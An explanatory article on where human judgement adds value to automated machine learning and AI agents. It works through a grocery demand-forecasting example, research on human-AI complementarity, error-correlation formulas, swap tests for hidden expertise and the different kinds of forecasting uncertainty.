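# People and automated machine learning: where human judgement adds value and how tools can use it

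## What automated machine learning does and what complementarity means

Machine learning builds predictive models by fitting them to past examples instead of relying on rules written by a programmer. Skilled people spend a lot of time deciding what the model should predict, which data it should learn from and which method to use. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses and tunes some of these steps. Older tools search a fixed set of methods. Since about 2024, AI agents (language models that write and run code, read the results and choose what to try next) have taken on more of the work. Users have to work out where a person still knows or judges something that the software misses, and how the software could use it.

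### One pipeline, from till records to orders

A grocery shop that orders fresh food every evening may want to predict the next day's demand. Practitioners use the word "pipeline" for all the steps from the shop's raw records to a forecast in daily use. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, divide the pipeline into five phases: understanding the problem, engineering the data, developing the model, deploying it, and monitoring and maintaining it.

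The shop owner first chooses a target, the quantity to predict. The owner cares about demand, which is what customers would buy if the shelves were full, but the till records only sales. The two differ on a day when the strawberries run out at noon. Suppose the owner settles for units sold per product per day and marks the days when a product ran out.

Next, someone joins the till records to the price list and the delivery log, removes duplicate entries and decides what to do about the week when the till was broken. They then use the cleaned table to compute features, which are the model's inputs, such as the day of the week, sales of the same product seven days earlier and whether tomorrow is a public holiday.

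Then the shop needs a model. A linear regression adds up weighted features. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training rather than learned during it, such as the number of trees and their maximum depth. Nobody can tell in advance which combination of method and hyperparameters will suit this shop, so the usual approach is to try several. The shop trains each candidate on, say, the first 22 months of its records, has it predict the last two, and measures how far the predictions miss on average. This average error is the candidate's validation score, a measure of its performance on data held back from training. The shop then chooses the candidate with the best score.

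Deployment connects the winning model to the nightly order. Monitoring compares the model's forecasts with the shop's actual sales, so that somebody notices when lunchtime sandwiches stop selling because a nearby office block has closed.

### From fixed menus to agents that write code

Classical AutoML developed around the middle of this chain. In *A literature review on automated machine learning*, Alcobaça and de Carvalho (2026) trace the field to John Rice's 1976 question of which algorithm is likely to perform best on a new problem. Some researchers tried to answer it from descriptions of the data. In 1992, for example, Aha derived rules for preferring one algorithm over another from features such as the number of classes and examples. Others searched by trial and error. In 1991, Ritter tuned a neural network with a genetic algorithm, which creates new settings from the better old ones,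 and it beat both the developers' default settings and specialists tuning by hand. Ritter attributed this to people's limited memory and their habit of sticking with familiar solutions, so human weakness was part of the case for automation from early on.

The first attempt to assemble a complete pipeline automatically came in 2009, according to *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019). It selected the preprocessing, the features and the algorithm together while tuning the hyperparameters of each. The formulation that later tools took up is that of Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*. They treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter and searched for

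$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)},\,\lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda}, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $A^{(j)}$ is one of the available algorithms, $\lambda$ is a setting of its hyperparameters from the permitted range $\Lambda^{(j)}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the algorithm's error with that setting on held-back data after training on the rest. The formula averages this error over $k$ different splits of the data and selects the algorithm and setting with the lowest average.

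Auto-WEKA could choose from 39 classification algorithms, 3 methods for searching through features and 8 for scoring them, and trying every combination would take far too long. Thornton and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimization. The software fits a statistical model that predicts a configuration's error from its settings. It picks the configuration with the largest expected improvement over the lowest error so far, trains and tests it, and updates the statistical model with the result. It repeats these steps until the time runs out. On 21 datasets, the configurations it selected often did much better than those from standard methods of selection and tuning.

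A person supplies everything on the right-hand side of that formula: the data, the measure of error, the list of algorithms and the permitted ranges. If the shop's table counts sold-out days as days of low demand, the search will favour models that reproduce that mistake.

Over the next few years, tools began to search a wider range of options. In 2016 one group published TPOT, a tool that optimizes whole pipelines, and another used reinforcement learning to search for the architecture of a neural network. The survey *AutoML* (2019) covered data preparation, feature engineering, hyperparameter tuning and architecture search, though the architecture search still combined operations from a predefined list. Agents removed that limit. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) contrasts classical AutoML, which works inside a parameterized search space, with agents, which can modify arbitrary code and so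 change the space as they go. For example, a classical tool can tune the shop's random forest, while an agent can also write the code that adds the dates of the school holidays, if it can find them.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a progression from systems that carry out a recognizable pipeline, to engineering agents that keep revising code to raise a score, to research agents that must also consider whether a result is new and reproducible. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 45 systems in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that most concentrated on exploring data and building models. Most neglected business understanding, at the start of the shop's pipeline, and deployment and monitoring, at the end.

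More freedom does not automatically give a better model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for improving the training of a small language model, with 24 hours each on one graphics processor and three runs per method. The score was bits per byte, where lower is better. The best classical optimizer, which chose values for 14 hyperparameters, averaged 0.9768. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6, which was free to rewrite the training code, averaged 0.9770, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. The best score, 0.9739, came from a hybrid of Claude Opus 4.6 and a different classical optimizer, which averaged 0.9785 on its own. This optimizer shared its internal state with the language model, which could replace the optimizer's proposals on 30% of the trials. The hybrid is called Centaur, a word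 that usually means a person working with a machine, but no person took part in its search.

### Complementarity and augmentation

People often confuse two claims about a person working with an algorithm, that the pair does better than the person alone and that it does better than the algorithm alone. Suppose a shop manager predicts which products will sell out tomorrow and is right for 70 products in 100, while an algorithm is right for 80. If the manager looks at the algorithm's answers before deciding and is right for 77, only the first claim is true.

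The manager has improved from 70 to 77. This is augmentation: a person helped by an algorithm does better than the person alone. But the shop would have had 80 by using the algorithm without the manager. Complementarity asks for more, namely that the two together do better than the better of the two alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, write the condition in terms of losses, or average errors:

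$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{person}}, L_{\text{algorithm}})$$

The pair has a loss of 0.23, compared with 0.30 for the manager alone and 0.20 for the algorithm alone, so the condition fails. Augmentation is a good reason to give the manager the tool, but if accuracy is all that matters, it does not yet justify keeping the manager in the decision.

How much the pair could have gained depends on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, the manager is right about 14 of the 20 products that the algorithm gets wrong, and the pair would score 94 by always following whichever of them was right. If the manager is wrong about all 20, no way of choosing between their answers can raise the score above 80. Even when the manager is right about 14 of them, the manager still has to recognize which ones they are. A manager who corrects 9 of the algorithm's mistakes but wrongly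 overrules it on 12 other products lowers the score to 77.

A person and an algorithm can gain by reaching an answer that neither had, as well as by picking the right one of their two answers. If the manager expects to sell 40 loaves, the algorithm predicts 60 and customers buy 50, the average of the two forecasts is exactly right.

According to Hemmer and colleagues, a person and an algorithm make different errors either because they have different information or because they process the same information differently. The manager may know, for example, that the street will be closed on Saturday. This is side information, meaning information that is relevant to the outcome and known to a person but missing from the algorithm's data. In one of their experiments, people valued houses with the help of a model trained on tabular data, and also saw a photograph that the model did not have. Those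 pairs achieved complementarity, although Hemmer and colleagues note that in the vast majority of earlier studies the team did worse than the AI alone.

Complementarity is also a narrow standard. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it can be established only once the true outcomes are known, so it cannot help the manager decide whether to overrule tonight's forecast. Two poor forecasters can satisfy it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also ignores the effort involved, and a gain of half a percentage point might take the manager an hour every evening. For the shop, the size of the gain and the effort it takes matter at least as much as whether there is a gain.

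### Risk, uncertainty and tacit knowledge

A common argument for keeping people involved is that they cope better with uncertainty. The word covers at least two situations, which the economist Frank Knight separated in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He called it risk when the odds are known or measurable, and uncertainty when they are not. Drawing a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls is a risk, but if the urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, the draw is uncertain. The uncertainty is greater still if the urn might contain something nobody has thought of.

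With two years of records, the shop can put reasonable odds on Tuesday's milk sales, though it cannot predict the exact figure. For a product it has never stocked, the odds are unknown. Before a burst water main empties the street, nobody may have even considered that possibility. A forecasting model can produce a number in each of these cases, and the numbers look alike. Missing odds handicap people as well, so whether the manager does better than the software in the last two cases needs to be tested.

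A different argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully as rules. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how they do it. The shop's buyer has tacit knowledge if pressing a few melons is enough to judge that the crate will not last until Saturday.

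Tacit knowledge and side information call for different treatment, because the manager can type in a road closure but the buyer has no way to enter the feel of a melon. Software can sometimes learn what people cannot state, as it does when it learns to recognize faces from examples without anyone writing down the rules. To learn from the melons, it would need the shop to record their condition, in photographs or firmness readings, and how long each crate lasted. Without such a record, the data cannot replace the buyer's judgement.

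### Two positions on what people add

The first position is that people still do better where data are scarce, where the world changes or where the relevant knowledge is implicit. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) offer some of the more direct evidence for this in *AgentDS Technical Report*. They ran a competition with 17 prediction tasks, including demand forecasting, across six industries. The 29 teams could use any AI tools they liked. Three coding agents working without human help would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th. The best solutions came from people who set the strategy and let AI write much of the code.

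That is a real gap, but the setting favoured the teams, which had ten days while the agents had ten minutes per task. The organizers had also generated the data so that off-the-shelf methods would do badly without insight into the industry. The competition is therefore a good test of whether such insight can help, but not of how often it is needed in practice. No group worked without AI, so the results cannot establish complementarity in the strict sense. All three agents also scored well above the median team, although the zeros teams received for skipped tasks probably lowered that median.

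The second position is that these advantages are temporary, or that people lose them in practice. Chess is the usual precedent for the claim that they are temporary. A player with a computer could once beat any computer playing alone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared software engineering to that period. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that he thinks the phase may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. His forecast is about programming, and he sells the technology. Chess also has fixed rules and no outside disruptions such as road closures. Khuat and colleagues discuss something closer to the shop's problem. They expect formulating the problem to be the last phase in which machine learning needs people, and even that need to ease eventually.

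The claim that people lose their advantage in practice also has support beyond forecasting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an algorithm's advice as independent of what they already know, when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a manager who raises an order because last Saturday was busy, when the forecast already includes that day's sales, counts the same fact twice. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of its new information minus the damage from such misuse. When the damage is larger, even advice that carries useful information makes the person's decision worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. When the evidence overlaps enough, the best arrangement is always to let either the person or the algorithm decide alone, rather than have the algorithm advise the person.

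*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines when a decision maker who is unsure how good an AI's predictions are can still be certain of benefiting from them. This is much easier when the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, so that one tends to be too high when the other is too low. But in data from real-world forecasting and social science benchmarks, people's errors were positively correlated with those of language models.

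Neither result rules out a lasting human contribution. The model in Amin and colleagues' paper ends in automation only if the algorithm keeps improving while people's use of it does not. It also implies that a better algorithm using the same sources would overlap with a person's knowledge about as much as before, so a better search of the till records would not reveal Saturday's road closure. But the shop can add sources. Once someone connects the council's roadworks calendar to the forecast, the manager no longer has the advantage of knowing about the closure.

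## Testing whether people add anything to an algorithm

Before the shop pays for a tool that lets its manager change the software's forecast, it can test whether the manager knows something the software misses. It needs a log with three entries for each product and day: the software's forecast, the manager's own forecast, written down before seeing the software's, and the actual sales. Keeping the log takes a few minutes each evening for some weeks. The shop can then compare the accuracy of the two forecasts, measure how far their errors overlap, and check whether the manager has information that isn't in the data.

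### What experiments have found on average

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

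The pairs did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So on average there was augmentation but no complementarity. The results varied widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular case, and two ways of splitting the results are more useful.

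When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together averaged −0.27 against the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the average was +0.19. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the last word. Only three experiments gave each its own part of the task. These averaged +0.22, but produced only four results.

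On this evidence, a manager may add more value by suggesting new features for the software to try than by reviewing every nightly forecast, though this is an extrapolation from quite different tasks.

The other split is by who was better alone. When the person was, the pair beat both, with an average of +0.46. When the AI was, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers happened to use the same set-up for several tasks, which makes the contrast easy to see:

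| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is more accurate than the AI needs only to gain something from its advice, while someone less accurate has to give up much of their own judgement just to match it. If the software is clearly more accurate in the shop's log, letting the manager make the final decision on every product is probably a mistake.

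So far, the results are similar with more capable AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, the pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the pairs fell short of the better of the person or the AI by 0.35, or by 0.20 when outlying experiments were removed. Experiments that divided the work between person and AI came closer to complementarity, which fits the earlier hint. But the researchers examined many such features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they do not treat the association as causal. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, although an auditing agent from a different model family found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a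 sample of 30 papers.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. The average difference between the human–AI pairs and the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap between the feedback and no-feedback conditions was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 and −0.31. This may be because people need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from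 one that only sounds good.

None of these studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. The possible effect of feedback still matters for the shop, where the manager sees the day's sales every evening. A test that stops after a week could underrate a manager who is still learning where the software goes wrong, so it makes sense to compare the later weeks with the first. The feedback is poorest on sold-out days, when sales understate demand.

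### Why the correlation of errors matters

A manager who is less accurate than the software can still improve the forecast, provided the two make sufficiently different errors. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. The manager's errors have a standard deviation of $h$, the software's have a standard deviation of $a$, and the correlation between them is $r$. A combined forecast that gives the manager a weight of $w$ and the software a weight of $1-w$ has an error variance of

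$$w^2h^2 + (1-w)^2a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rha$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so lower is better. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight, and substituting that weight gives the lowest variance the two can reach:

$$w^* = \frac{a^2 - rha}{h^2 + a^2 - 2rha} \qquad\qquad V^* = \frac{h^2a^2(1-r^2)}{h^2 + a^2 - 2rha}$$

Say the manager's errors have a standard deviation of 2 loaves and the software's a standard deviation of 1. The software alone then has a variance of 1, and the best combination depends on the correlation:

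| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the manager | Variance of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

If the errors are unrelated, the manager reduces the variance by a fifth despite being a much weaker forecaster than the software. At a correlation of 0.5, the manager adds nothing. The best weight on the manager's forecast is zero when $r = a/h$, so the weaker the person is relative to the software, the lower the correlation at which they stop adding anything. Above that correlation, the best weight is negative. The combination then treats the manager's forecast as a sign of an error that both share, and moves away from that forecast. This is risky in practice because a small error in estimating $r$ can turn the gain into a loss.

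The weights matter too. With unrelated errors, a plain average of the two forecasts has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the software alone. An average with the best weights is never worse than the better forecast, because the other forecast can have a weight of zero. Amin and colleagues similarly find that an algorithm's advice could not hurt a person who used it optimally, though experts would gain less from it than novices.

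The shop has to estimate the correlation from its log, and the estimate will be rough if the log is short. With 50 independent pairs of errors and an estimated correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53. That interval includes 0.5, the correlation at which this manager would be no help.

Accuracy figures cannot show whether people add anything to an algorithm without the correlation between their judgements and the algorithm's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a more general result by Peng and colleagues that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule for combining the two judgements uses only each side's overall accuracy.

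Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated these correlations for image recognition. In their study, 145 people and five types of neural network sorted 1,200 pictures, each distorted to four degrees, into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. Their statistical model estimates how strongly each person or network leans towards each category, and how closely those leanings correlate once the right answer is taken into account. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks.

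Because of this lower correlation, combining a person's answer with a network's could be more accurate than combining two networks, even when each network was better than the person. But a mixed pair beat both two people and two networks only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. According to the paper's calculations, this range would be wider if the errors of people and networks were unrelated, but still limited.

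Steyvers and colleagues also had people rate their confidence as low, medium or high. On the most distorted pictures, using these ratings raised the accuracy of the simplest combination from 63.6% to 68.6%. The shop could add such a rating to its log with almost no extra work. However, the researchers combined the answers purely by statistics, and no participant saw a network's answer.

The formula assumes that the shop knows how accurate the software is. If it doesn't, positively correlated errors make a gain hard to guarantee. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, the AI must then be informative enough, and the person's own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.963 with people's on one set of forecasting questions, and of 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. Only one of the prompts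 designed to make the model think differently from people turned a correlation negative. It told the model to reason as a contrarian, and it had this effect only for the survey experiments. The shop is in an easier position, because a few weeks of sales will show how accurate its software is.

### Swapping predictions to detect hidden knowledge

A correlation describes the manager and only one version of the software. A better model trained on the same records might eliminate the manager's contribution. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a person has information that no model could extract from the available data.

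Accuracy is not enough to answer this. Suppose demand depends partly on patterns in the till records and partly on what is happening in the street. The software knows only the records but weighs them precisely. The manager knows about both but thinks in rough terms, such as "busier" or "quieter", and is sometimes swayed by mood. The software may well be more accurate, yet only the manager's forecast contains anything about the street. Alur and colleagues test the opposite assumption, that the person adds nothing. If $X$ stands for the data, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ for the person's prediction, they write it as

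$$H_0: \; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

In words, once the data are known, the person's prediction has no further connection with the outcome.

The test starts by pairing past cases whose data are identical, or as close as possible. For the shop, a pair might be two Tuesdays in June with the same price and the same recent sales. Say the manager forecast 30 loaves for the first and 50 for the second, and the shop sold 35 and 48. The squared errors add up to 29. Swapping the two forecasts raises the total to 549. The manager could tell apart two days for which a model working from these data would have to give the same forecast.

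One such pair is weak evidence, because a manager with no extra knowledge would get the two days the right way round half the time, so the test uses many pairs. A computer goes through the pairs, swapping the two forecasts in each with a 50% chance, and adds up the errors. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the manager knows nothing beyond the data, the real forecasts are equivalent to another random arrangement, and their total error has no reason to be unusually low. If only a tiny share of the shuffled versions have a total error as low as the real one, the manager probably knows something that isn't in the data.

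Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals' emergency departments. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or, if sent home, return to hospital within 30 days.

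The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of the patients, compared with 79% for a rule that admits everyone with a score above 7. That comparison is unfair to the doctors, who were deliberately cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the rule would have admitted 73%. With a cut-off of 1, the rule is nearly as cautious as the doctors and was right for 60% of the patients.

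The swaps were more revealing. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It made no difference in the rest, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A result this lopsided would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With only 100 pairs, swapping made the result worse in 5 and better in 1, which was not conclusive, so the test needs a lot of data even when doctors do have knowledge beyond those nine facts.

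The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. A model trained only on those nine facts could not make up for the missing information, but one that also had a reliable list of each patient's medicines might.

The test assumes that the person's prediction does not affect the outcome, and a shop could easily break this assumption. If the manager's forecast sets the order, a forecast of 30 loaves limits sales to 30. The manager will then look well informed on every day that the bread sells out. To avoid this, the software can set the orders during the test while the manager's forecasts go only into the log. Two days with the same software inputs then get the same order, and so the same limit on sales.

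A negative result can also be misleading. The more columns the shop's table has, the harder it is to find two days that match, and with few good pairs the test can miss knowledge the manager has.

### Finding the cases where a person helps

Even if the manager does know something, consulting the manager about every product would be wasteful. Exact matching is little help in choosing which products to ask about. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the emergency patients by the same nine facts and got 669 groups. Most groups had only a handful of patients, too few to tell whether the doctors' judgement is valuable there.

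Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, solve this with a looser idea of what it means for cases to look alike, which they call algorithmic indistinguishability. The user first decides which models would be practical for the task, a set $\mathcal{F}$. A group of cases $S$ is indistinguishable to those models if none of them can do more than weakly track the outcome within the group:

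$$\left|\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X), Y \mid X \in S\big)\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small number. An existing algorithm can divide the cases into groups that approximately meet this condition. Within a group, the models are almost no further help in predicting outcomes, so if the person's predictions still correlate with the outcomes there, the person is adding something the models missed. The final step is to fit a simple regression in each group to predict the outcome from the person's prediction. If the two are unrelated in a group, the regression gives the person's prediction a weight of zero.

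For outcomes between 0 and 1, such as whether a product sells out, Alur and colleagues prove that this lowers the mean squared error in a group by at least $4\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$ compared with any of the models. If the covariance is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is negligible, the error falls by at least 0.04. The proof assumes perfectly estimated groups and regressions, so the gain is less certain on real data.

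They tried the idea on 500 chest X-rays, comparing eight leading models with three radiologists at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, neither group was clearly better. But for 148 of the patients (29.6%), all eight models reported the condition and so could not separate the sick from the healthy. Among these patients, the three radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy ones but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the sick ones. The value of this trade-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm.

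The radiologists saw only the X-rays, as the models did, so side information cannot explain the result. They must have read the same images differently. However, the reference answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists. This may make the radiologists look more accurate than they are, since a mistake that most radiologists make would count as correct.

In the emergency-room data, the follow-up study found seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide any further. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 patients held back for testing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The doctors knew something that was missing from the data, but using their decisions for every patient made little difference on average.

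Using it selectively looked more promising. The researchers considered policies that, for each of the seven groups, either admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor. Two of these policies show the range:

| Policy | Decisions automated | Admitted among patients with a bad outcome | Admitted among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide every case | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
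| Automatic admission for the highest-risk group only | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The last policy would spare many patients an unnecessary stay, but medical guidelines call for an algorithm to catch at least 99% of the patients at risk, so a hospital probably could not adopt it. The researchers also compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so luck probably makes the most attractive ones look somewhat better than they are.

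In the shop, the groups that benefit from the manager's judgement might be new products or the days before a public holiday. A tool could then ask the manager about those groups and order the milk without asking.

### From a positive test to a working tool

Alur and colleagues describe a positive swap test as a necessary condition for complementarity. A positive result shows that the manager has something to add, but the final order may not reflect it, because people often follow bad advice and reject good advice.

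How the person and the AI exchange information may matter a great deal. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People got 55.5% right alone, and GPT-4o got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

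Riedl and Weidmann then analysed a second experiment, in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with an AI's answer and explanation. They could not reply to the AI. The people with advice did better on average, almost entirely because they accepted the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than the people working alone. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

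The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so they do not prove that conversation made the difference. But a screen that shows the manager a forecast and a box for changing it is much more like the second experiment than the first.

For this reason the shop should also run a pilot with the actual tool. Campagner and colleagues propose recording whether the person's first judgement, the algorithm's answer and the final decision were each right. If the manager never departs from an answer on which both agree, only the disagreements matter, and the pair beats both sides when two conditions hold:

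- The manager corrects more of the software's mistakes than the number of its right answers that the manager wrongly overrules.
- The manager drops a wrong judgement for the software's right answer more often than the reverse.

The manager in the earlier sell-out example fails the first condition, with 9 corrections and 12 wrong overrides. The shop can also use these counts to see what to fix, which it could not do with a single accuracy figure.

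The pilot should run long enough to catch changes in the manager's behaviour, because a manager who checks every forecast in the first month may hardly look at them by the sixth. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that an algorithm's strong advantage can make people less willing to correct it, which they call a dominance trap.

The shop will also need to repeat the swap test when its data change. Once it connects the roadworks calendar, a day with a road closure no longer matches one without, so it has to form the pairs again. If there are plenty of good pairs and swapping the manager's forecasts no longer makes the forecasts less accurate, the calendar has probably replaced what the manager knew.

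## Telling apart the kinds of uncertainty

The swap test can show that the manager knows something that isn't in the data, but it does not explain why a particular forecast went wrong. Suppose the software forecasts 60 lunchtime sandwiches and the shop sells 40. A few regulars may have happened to stay at home. Staff from the office block next door may have been away on a training day, which the manager knew about but the data didn't include. The block may have closed for good, so that two years of records are no longer a good guide to demand. Or the owner may never have decided whether 20 wasted sandwiches are worse than 20 disappointed customers, in which case nobody can say how bad the forecast was.

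People use the word "uncertainty" for all four situations, but each calls for a different response:

| Situation | How to recognise it | What a person could add |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Very different models miss on the same days, in both directions, and nobody could have named the reason beforehand | No accuracy, but a decision about how much spare stock to hold |
| Missing information | Someone knew the reason beforehand, and the table has no column for it | The fact itself, or a new source of data |
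| A changed world | Errors start to fall on one side and stay there | Whether the change will last, and which old records to drop |
| An unclear goal | The best model changes with the measure of error, and nobody can say which measure matters | A choice between goals |

### Noise and missing information

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

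$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(E[Y\mid X]-\hat f(X))^2\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is what the table records about a case, and $\hat f$ is the model. Sales differ even among days that look identical in the shop's table, but a model has to give all those days the same forecast. The first term is the spread in sales among those days, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The second term, learning error, is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the true average for those days. A better search over models can shrink only the learning error.

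"Irreducible" is a misleading word, though, because a new column can shrink the first term. Suppose sandwich sales on matching days average 60 when the office block is full and 40 when it has a training day. Both kinds of day are equally common, and sales vary around each average with a variance of 25. Without the block's calendar, the best forecast is 50, and the expected squared error is 125. With the calendar, the error falls to 25, so four fifths of what looked like noise was due to missing information.

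Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that any claim about how predictable something is depends on the information available at the time. They separate true randomness from errors that people could in principle remove, which come from an imperfect model, missing or badly measured features, and a badly measured target. Since nobody can measure true randomness directly, nobody can be sure that a forecast can't be improved.

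The Fragile Families Challenge shows how hard it is to tell the kinds of uncertainty apart. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams received data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The data covered the child's first nine years in 12,942 variables, from interviews with parents and teachers to vocabulary tests. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the predictions on the other half.

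The organisers scored each entry by how much it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no reduction and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark regression did almost as well, and beat many entries, with only four variables that a domain expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

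This is limited evidence for expertise, because the expert only chose the variables and the regression set their weights. Choosing variables well is also hard. When some researchers working on the same challenge kept only the variables that surveyed experts and laypeople thought mattered, their predictions became less accurate. The challenge also included no forecasts from people who knew the families, so we can't tell from it whether a teacher or a grandmother would have done better.

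The entries' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth. Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, and that combining the entries helped little. If the shop sees the same pattern, with a linear regression, a random forest and an agent's own code all making large errors on the same days, another week of searching will probably achieve little, because the cause is either noise or something missing from the table.

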